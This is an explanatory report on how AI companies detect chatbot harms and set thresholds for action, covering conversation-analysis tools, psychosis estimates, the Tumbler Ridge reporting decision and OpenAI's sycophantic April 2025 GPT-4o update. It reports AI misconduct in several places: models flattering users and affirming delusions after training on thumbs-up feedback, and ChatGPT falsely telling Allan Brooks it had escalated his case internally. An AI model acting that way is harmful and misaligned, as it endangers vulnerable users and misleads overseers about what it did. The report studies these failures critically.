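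Many complaints about one product can also hide a problem with another. Fusaroli and colleagues found that reports of muscle breakdown in people taking statins had obscured a similar pattern with the antidepressant venlafaxine. Without the statin reports, the pattern would have been visible in 2003 rather than 2010. Similarly, version B could look normal only because version A is also bad. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it returned to the March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with users).

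### Searching conversations under privacy controls

Many users never complain, so a company also has to look at what happens in conversations, which may contain things people have told nobody else. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The tool discards groups that involve too few people or conversations, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts can then see, for example, that many people are asking for help with dreams, without reading anyone's conversations.

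In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the invented company could easily afford to do something similar.

The privacy rules could hide the problem the owner is looking for. If a tool discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it would miss a fault that appeared in only 30. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. This makes rare problems easier to find but gives users less privacy. Even the ordinary summaries may expose private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how someone could extract it.

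Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That category covers inventing facts as well as confirming delusional beliefs, so the figure isn't a rate of delusions. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which the researchers consider a minimum, since many users would never mention it.

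More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose measure of agreement, because there were only four levels and a rating of "moderate" would count as close enough to "severe".

The same researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If delusional users tend to like what the chatbot tells them, the 60 complaints about version B could come from a small fraction of the people affected.

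### How common signs of psychosis are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users were in more than one group.

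OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, asked outside clinicians to check them, and looked for those signs in a sample of conversations. It warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. One difficulty is that these signs are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis. A classifier that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be real cases.

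False alarms would also make it harder to compare two versions. If real cases doubled under version B, flagged messages would rise only from about 1,090 to 1,180 per million. Someone looking at a chart of daily flags might not notice. Reviewers would have to read a sample of flagged messages from each version to detect the change.

OpenAI's 0.07% isn't comparable to the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour could mislead someone. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some users would have had psychosis anyway. The sample dates from after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so it doesn't show how common such conversations were that spring, when GPT-4o was flattering people. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900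 million weekly users, but OpenAI's update that month contained no new estimate.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

A company can have the right measuring tools and still miss a user in trouble. Fortune described the spiral of one such user, Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler studied the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

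Adler tested some of ChatGPT's messages with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly earlier that year. The sample contained 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers detected "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of the messages and praise for the user's uniqueness in more than 90%.

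These percentages come from a single conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly. To find out whether the classifiers could identify people in danger, someone would have to run them on ordinary conversations too, which OpenAI had the data to do. If the classifiers also flagged unwavering agreement in most chats about recipes, they would be of little use.

Adler said the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time, so either nobody acted on the warnings or the company never generated them.

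When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the problem to OpenAI. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), the chatbot replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and hours later it claimed to have submitted several critical flags. Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological effect on him. The team sent advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him, and then more generic messages, even after he asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

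A chatbot's false promise to report a problem can also keep a user who believes it from complaining to the company. The hypothetical owner should therefore check whether version B makes such promises. They could also search for conversations in which users asked the chatbot to pass on a complaint, since those complaints probably never reached anyone.

### When to close a concern

If the repeated conversations, the evaluation and the complaints all point to version B, the owner in this example should refer the case for a full investigation, even though nobody yet knows how many users are at risk. If the two versions behave alike, the owner can close the concern about the update, provided the tests used the right version, included long conversations and were large enough to detect a difference that matters.

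A few tests without a failure don't show that a concern is unfounded, just as a run of safe shuttle flights didn't show that foam loss was harmless. Even 50 good replies can't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent, which could affect many people if the product has millions of users.

Closing a concern shouldn't prevent anyone from reopening it. When the European Medicines Agency calls a safety signal "refuted" after a full assessment, it means only that nobody can establish a causal link at that time. The owner in the invented example could write down what would justify another look, such as five new complaints or a change to the reward signal.

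Sometimes there is no evidence because nobody has looked for any. In April 2025 OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. An executive who asked for data on sycophancy could truthfully have been told there was none, but that would not have justified dismissing the testers who thought the update felt off. Even after a search, a lack of complaints or an unremarkable reporting ratio is weak evidence of safety, because the people affected may not be reporting the problem.

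The company's log should distinguish "tested and not found" from "not tested". An untested concern should stay open, with a named person responsible for building the missing test and a date for the result. If the test can't be ready before the launch, that person should tell whoever approves the launch that nobody has measured the risk.

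## Setting the threshold for action

Even a careful check rarely settles whether an update is dangerous. Days before launch, the invented company may have some repeated conversations, a small evaluation and many complaints about version B. It needs a threshold, the level of evidence or severity at which it must take a set action. A low threshold leads to more false alarms, which may delay a harmless update, while a high one leads to more misses, which may allow the release of an update that feeds people's delusions. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but with the same evidence, the company can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

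### What each mistake costs

Suppose the company thinks there is a probability p that version B would do serious harm. Holding the launch is a mistake only if version B is harmless, so the expected cost of holding it is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Launching is a mistake only if version B is harmful, so the expected cost of launching is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. The company should hold the launch when

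p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. The company should then hold version B even if it is 97% sure that the update is harmless, because the remaining 3% chance of harm is above the threshold. Launching may therefore be wrong even if a manager correctly objects that the evidence doesn't prove anything.

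This version of the rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If acting prevents a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss). If it prevented half the harm, the threshold would be about 3.8%.

Any threshold for delaying a launch implies a judgment about how bad a needless delay is compared with a harmful launch, even if nobody has worked out the ratio. Some people will object to weighing a death against a late launch, and nobody can put exact figures on either. But a manager who wanted to be 90% sure of harm before delaying an update would be treating a needless delay as nine times as bad as a harmful launch, a ratio few managers would defend in writing.

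The probability is also a guess, but a rough guess may be enough. If colleagues' estimates for version B range from 5% to 30%, all of them are above the 2% threshold, and the company can hold the launch without further debate. If they range from 0.5% to 5%, another day of testing could change the decision.

A company also needs different thresholds for different actions. It could stop adding users to the A/B test with very little harm. If stopping did a thousandth as much harm as missing a real problem, and would prevent most of the harm from that problem, a probability of about 0.1% that the problem is real would justify it. Withdrawing a product that millions of people rely on does far more harm and needs stronger evidence.

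### When most alarms are false

People who plan violence are probably much rarer than people who show signs of psychosis, so searching automatically for violent plans is likely to produce an even larger share of false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 800 million users and one in a million is planning to hurt someone. A program searches their conversations, catching 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flagging 0.01% of the others. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and confirm 80% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones.

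| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | About 800 million | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 720 | About 80,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 576 | About 800 | 42% |

Dangerous users are so rare that the detector produces about 111 false alarms for every true one. A flag alone would not justify action under the 2% threshold, but one upheld by human review would.

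Reporting all 1,376 remaining users to the police would still mean reporting about 800 harmless people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a false report is compared with a missed attack. If it is half as bad, the threshold is 33% and the company should report them all. If it is equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the company should report none of them without more evidence. In practice, reviewers could rank the cases and report only the most worrying. Whatever the company decides, another 224 dangerous users will go unreported because the detector missed 80 of them and reviewers dismissed 144.

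Reviewing 80,720 flags at ten minutes per conversation would take about 13,500 hours. Eight or nine full-time reviewers could handle them if they arrived over a year, but the company would need more than 300 if that many arrived every week.

The base rate is much higher for an employee's warning about a model. EMA's reviewers sent fewer than 3% of potential drug signals to PRAC in 2025. If staff concerns were right only that often, the base rate would still be more than 20,000 times as high as in the example, and a colleague could raise the probability further in an afternoon by repeating the conversation. So although low base rates are a good reason to distrust an automatic flag, they don't justify ignoring a colleague who can reproduce a problem.

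### Alarm fatigue

Reviewers may also become less accurate as false alarms accumulate, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 87% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had faced more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so heavier workloads may explain part of the delay.

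Rarity can make people miss things even when they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Real flags are about as rare in the invented example, at 0.9% of those the reviewers see.

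Reading a conversation takes longer than scanning a picture, so these figures may not carry over to chatbots. The Pulitzer Center describes an OpenAI team that could not keep up with disturbing messages. This suggests that overload is a real problem there, but the account doesn't show how many dangerous conversations the team misjudged.

If fatigue does affect reviewers, a more sensitive detector can lead them to find fewer dangerous users. Suppose the company adjusts its detector to catch 95% of dangerous users, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05%. Reviewers now receive 760 true flags and about 400,000 false ones. If they still recognised 80% of the true cases, they would find 608, slightly more than before. If the extra work reduced that to 60%, they would find 456, 120 fewer than with the weaker detector. A company could check for this by slipping old conversations into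 the queue, including some that experts had already judged dangerous, and counting how many of those the reviewers caught.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known dispute over a threshold at an AI company concerned a dangerous user more than a model's behaviour. Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

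Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. According to police, on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, then went to her former school, where she killed five students and a member of staff before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, then shared it with the police.

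OpenAI's standard required the risk to be both credible and imminent. Almost eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, so an investigator could have found the threat credible in June but seen no sign that an attack was close. Imminence is a sensible condition for sending officers to someone's home that night, but it is less useful for deciding whether to keep investigating, because a person can remain dangerous for months. The ban also made it harder for OpenAI to notice if the threat grew, since it could no longer see what Van Rootselaar was writing unless it found the new account.

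It is unclear whether a report to the police would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to decide what they could lawfully do about someone who had described violence to a chatbot, and then keep monitoring that person for most of a year.

### The same words, a lower threshold

OpenAI explained its changes in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier to refine its criteria. Reviewers could now find an imminent risk even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

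The company therefore started revising its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had rechecked accounts that reviewers had declined to report under the old criteria. A company that lowers a threshold should look again at recent cases that fell just short of the old one, since some of them may now qualify. It should also count how many harmless users the new criteria would catch. OpenAI's statement that the new criteria would have caught the June account covers only one case, whose outcome was already known, and does not show how many false reports the criteria would add.

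In April, Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the company's procedure. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to colleagues, who investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

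The wording is almost the same as in 2025, although the company now accepts less explicit evidence. Two reviewers can agree on the words "imminent" and "credible" and still disagree about whether they apply to a real conversation. Written examples of cases just above and just below the threshold would guide reviewers more than another adjective would.

OpenAI's staff have disagreed over when to report users to the authorities. At one meeting, some employees pushed to do so more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. To measure how much reviewers differ, the company could ask them to judge the same old cases separately before discussing them. If they split evenly on a case, then whether a real user is reported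 in a similar one depends on which reviewer handles it.

### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families of people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They accused the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September.

The newer complaints make a more serious claim about how OpenAI made its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. One complaint makes this claim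 "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it at first hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

OpenAI denies this account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon said that he himself oversees the investigators and the legal department, and that political and public-relations concerns play no part in these cases. In the quoted denial, Kwon does not address whether the investigators had recommended going to the police.

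David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 18 September, Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases. Three days later the province itself sued. It wants money for the town's recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Its suit also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

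The right remedy depends on which account is true. If managers honestly applied a rule that demanded too much evidence, new criteria could prevent a repeat. If executives overruled investigators who thought the case already met the rule, new criteria would achieve little unless OpenAI also changed who makes the final decision.

### The privacy case for a high threshold

There are good reasons to make it hard for a company to report its users. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many who write about violence are working on a novel, venting anger or trying to understand the news. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company could not normally read them. Automated systems would scan for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, could reach a small team of human reviewers.

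OpenAI already treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. A police visit may do a suicidal person more harm than good, which in the formula both increases the harm from acting and reduces the benefit.

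A false report can do serious damage. Futurism asked how OpenAI would find a user's exact location, and how it would guard against "swatting", in which someone makes threats in another person's name to bring armed police to that person's door. Even a report about the right person can leave the facts in dispute. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI told the FBI about conversations in which he had allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A company that reports a conversation should send both sides of it. If the lawyer is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged the farmer or had treated the exchange as fiction.

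Other reports have probably protected people. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would wait for his ex-girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI told the FBI. Detectives matched the chat logs to text messages he had sent her and arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty to three charges and was sentenced to eight years' probation.

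Huxiu also raises the concern that users will censor themselves once they know a company may report them. People with violent thoughts might then lose a chance to calm down or get help, and the company would get no warning. Psychotherapists have faced this problem since the Tarasoff case in the 1970s, in which California's highest court ruled that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that adopted such duties at different times and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because some patients avoided treatment or stopped being candid. This is one study, and its findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots, but it shows that a lower threshold for reporting could cause some deaths as well as prevent others.

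US law allows companies to disclose users' messages in an emergency but does not require it, which leaves much of this choice to them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty would stop a company from ignoring a threat for commercial reasons. It might also lead companies to report every doubtful case to protect themselves, and the police would then have to find the few real threats among many false alarms.

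Privacy is a much weaker argument against acting on a faulty model than against reporting a user. If the invented company holds back version B by mistake, it reports no innocent user to the police, and the main harm is a delay. The threshold for holding an update should therefore be far lower than the threshold for reporting a user. A company that applied a "credible and imminent" standard to both would wait too long to fix its own product.

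### More reports, unknown accuracy

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. At the earlier rate of 15 to 30 a year, it would have made four to eight in three months, so the rate has risen at least 25-fold if both figures count the same thing. Looser criteria probably explain part of the rise. Better detection or more users may also have contributed.

The total does not show whether OpenAI's decisions have improved. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many reports led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations it had reviewed. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many reports the police found baseless, and how many users hurt someone after the company had reviewed but not reported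 them. Arrests are also an imperfect measure, because police may arrest an innocent person, or may prevent a crime by visiting early, leaving no way to prove it would have happened.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its standard. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faced a felony charge in October 2026 after the company reported her conversations with Claude. By December, the company had made two police reports within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). A company could publish its general standard and the results while keeping its list of warning signs private, since a detailed public rule would tell dangerous users what to avoid saying.

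### Severity levels for a faulty model

For faults in a model, a company can turn these ideas into a short table that staff can use without calculating anything. Each level pairs an amount of evidence with a proportionate action, and stronger evidence or more serious harm moves a case up a level. The company should write the table before a warning arrives, because managers with a launch date to meet will be tempted to define "serious" in a way that excludes the warning they have just received.

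The deadlines below are invented. They are shorter than the three working days that drug companies have to report an emerging safety issue, because an AI company can restore an earlier chatbot version within about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

| Level | Evidence needed | Deadline for acting | Interim action | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One plausible report of behaviour that could hurt someone | Next working day | Name an owner, repeat the test and read a daily sample of conversations | The employee reports that version B praised a user's theory about number plates |
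| Limit | A colleague reproduces the behaviour and finds it clearly more common in the new version, or several users report the same dangerous behaviour | 24 hours after the result | Add no users to the A/B test, and hold the launch until the investigation ends | Version B praises the theory in eight runs out of ten and version A in one |
| Roll back | A credible report of serious harm, or of a narrow escape, with a plausible link to the new version | The same day | Return all test users to the old version and check whether it has the same fault | A user of version B stops taking his medication after the chatbot praises his insight |

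The table doesn't require proof that the chatbot caused the harm, even for a rollback. The user who stopped his medication might have done so anyway, and an investigator could spend weeks finding out. Returning the test users to version A would disrupt few people, because most customers never had version B. After a full launch, the same step would disrupt many more, so the company might first change the chatbot's instructions while it prepared to restore the old version.

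On the evidence so far, the invented case belongs at "limit". If the owner repeats the conversations on the second day, the company should stop enlarging the test by the third day, a week before the launch. The owner can use that week to run the longer evaluation and ask a psychiatrist to compare the replies. If the difference turns out to be a fluke, the owner can lift the limit and version B can still launch on time, with the company having lost a few days of test data.

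## Weighing a warning against engagement figures

A company deciding whether to hold a launch has to compare the risk of harm with what it would lose by waiting, and it usually has much better figures for the loss. Suppose the invented company's A/B test shows that 40% of users return each day with version A and 40.8% with version B. The product manager can put that gain on a chart, but the case against version B is harder to reduce to a single number. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025 and later said it had chosen wrongly.

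### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o that spring, each trained slightly differently. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave them to some users in A/B tests. A version that staff came to call HH clearly won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

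The model-behaviour team's unease about HH was the main evidence against launching it. OpenAI says that its automated tests generally looked good and that the people in the trial seemed to like the update. The company then had to decide whether to withhold HH "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day, when Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one of the more dangerous answers, given to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking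 your truth so clearly and powerfully".

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, which had been the default for a few days. It went back to GG, the version from late March, which Altman also thought too sycophantic. An older version might have flattered users less, but GG was better at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. This second decision, which returned GG to hundreds of millions of people, received much less attention than the first and lasted longer.

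OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Two accounts of the same warning

OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model-behaviour team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

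Both accounts could be true. Staff may have used the word among themselves and left it out of their test results, and OpenAI acknowledges that people there had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If the decision-makers heard only that HH felt off, they had to trust the testers' taste against favourable data, and better reporting would help. If they heard that HH flattered people, they had a specific claim that someone could check in a day, and OpenAI had told its models to avoid that fault in its published rules. In that case, the company knew what the problem was and gave the usage figures more weight.

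Neither account identifies who approved the launch, and the Georgetown brief lists this as an open question. Neither mentions a formal recommendation to hold back HH, so on the public evidence the launch didn't strictly override one. The testers had doubts, but nobody had to make a formal recommendation for or against launch.

The accounts also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". It was more balanced than HH, but a reader would hardly guess from this description that the chief executive thought it flattered people too.

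### What the A/B test counted

In its trials, OpenAI recorded thumbs up and thumbs down, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these. HH had also been rewarded in training for earning thumbs up, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by a measure the model had already learned to raise. A good result showed that the training had worked but didn't establish that the model was good for people.

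Averages made the problem worse because they can hide harm to a small share of users. Suppose a million people try version B and it leads 350 of them into delusions. If all 350 stopped using the chatbot, the share of people returning each day would fall by at most 0.035 percentage points. Nobody would notice that loss in the invented trial, where the share rose by 0.8 points, more than 20 times as much. If the 350 instead came back more often because the chatbot kept confirming their beliefs, the harm would appear in the figures as a small improvement.

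People in the trial liked HH, but many other users complained within hours of its release. OpenAI's most vocal users may not resemble the average person in a trial. People in a trial also choose between two answers in seconds, and praise that is pleasant once can become irritating when repeated. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

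A longer trial would probably detect the irritation but might miss delusions, because someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a great truth may be very satisfied with it for weeks.

### How many people a trial needs

Could an A/B test have detected the harm if OpenAI had measured it? The answer depends on how rare the harm is. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard formula for the number of people in each is:

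n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of users affected under the old version and p₂ the share under the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were equally safe, the trial would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five.

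Take OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and suppose an update raised it by half, to 0.105%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0006995 + 0.0010489) ÷ 0.00035² ≈ 112,000

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups together would have made up fewer than one user in 2,000. Detection errors would increase the number of people needed. If a classifier caught 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, each group would need about 283,000 people, which OpenAI could also have managed. OpenAI has not published the size of HH's trial, but it wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so even a huge trial would have missed the effect.

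Now suppose the harm is much rarer, such as a stay in hospital, and the update raises it from 10 to 15 users per million:

n = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.000015) ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 7.8 million

| | More common harm | Rarer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under the old version | 0.07% | 10 per million |
| Rate under the new version | 0.105% | 15 per million |
| People needed in each group | About 112,000 | About 7.8 million |
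| Expected cases, old version | About 78 | About 78 |
| Expected cases, new version | About 118 | About 118 |

The expected numbers of cases are the same because, when a harm is rare, a trial's power depends almost entirely on how many cases it contains. Roughly 40 additional people would have to be harmed before the company could expect to confirm the problem. When the harm is a hospital stay, no company should run that trial deliberately, and most couldn't enrol the 15 million users it would need.

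A trial can also be too short to detect some harms. Allan Brooks's spiral lasted about three weeks, so a five-day trial could miss many cases like his even if it enrolled ten million people.

An A/B test can't supply evidence of rare or slow harms, even if an executive insists on seeing it there. For these harms, a company needs evidence that doesn't require waiting for users to get hurt, such as repeated test conversations with an invented user. Perhaps only one user in 100,000 thinks that number plates carry messages, but a tester can play that user many times in an afternoon.

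### Whether people's liking shows that they benefit

The argument for using engagement figures is better than critics sometimes admit. People usually know whether a product helps them, and they know things about their own lives that a safety team doesn't. OpenAI says it tracks return visits for much the same reason. If a new version gave clearer answers to homework questions, more people would come back, and the company would be right to count those visits in the new version's favour.

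*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, quotes Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, says her AI companion made her more confident, and fears that removing the model could lead some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep the model or make related protests.

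If these accounts are accurate, a safety team that counted only the people GPT-4o harmed would miss people it helped, and withdrawing a warm chatbot could cause deaths as well as prevent them. Testimonials cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because they include only people who came forward. The same is true of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o, compiled by the Human Line Project, a support group. A fair study would look equally carefully for crises that chatbots prevented and those they caused.

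But users' preference for a model doesn't prove that it serves them well. The Georgetown brief cites research by Anthropic in which convincingly written sycophantic answers were sometimes preferred to correct ones. A person choosing between two answers often can't tell which is right, perhaps because they asked about something they didn't know. Frequent use isn't a reliable sign that someone is doing well either, since the heaviest users in OpenAI's research with MIT had the worst outcomes on average.

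The argument is weakest for the people in the invented case. We normally defer to people's choices because we assume they can judge the results. A chatbot that persuades a man that number plates carry messages has damaged the judgement he would use to rate it. His family may also suffer much of the harm, and they have no way to rate it.

So the invented company could give its return figures considerable weight when it compares the two versions' clarity or speed, and very little when it asks whether version B encourages delusions. It should also avoid exaggerating what it would lose by waiting. If it holds version B for three weeks, it loses only three weeks of the extra visits, because engineers may be able to remove the flattery and keep whatever else people liked.

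### Replika, break reminders and Code Orange

OpenAI has made safety decisions under very different amounts of commercial pressure. The pressure was low in 2020, when ChatGPT did not exist and Replika was one of several developers paying to use OpenAI's language model. Use of Replika's companion app boomed during the pandemic, and sexually charged conversations were common. According to Steven Adler, who was at OpenAI at the time, when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

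Those posts, and Gretchen Krueger's tests of how the model answered vulnerable people, led to a debate in memos and on Slack before the two companies parted. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But OpenAI was giving up only one customer, and its staff then cared more about impressive research than about usage. When Nick Turley began tracking how much people used ChatGPT in 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter.

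One suggestion at OpenAI was to remind people to take breaks from ChatGPT. The reminders were meant solely to shorten some sessions, so any success might look like a loss on the product team's charts. That may help explain why the researchers hesitated to push for them and why OpenAI took months to add them.

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusions. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo with the 5% growth goal.

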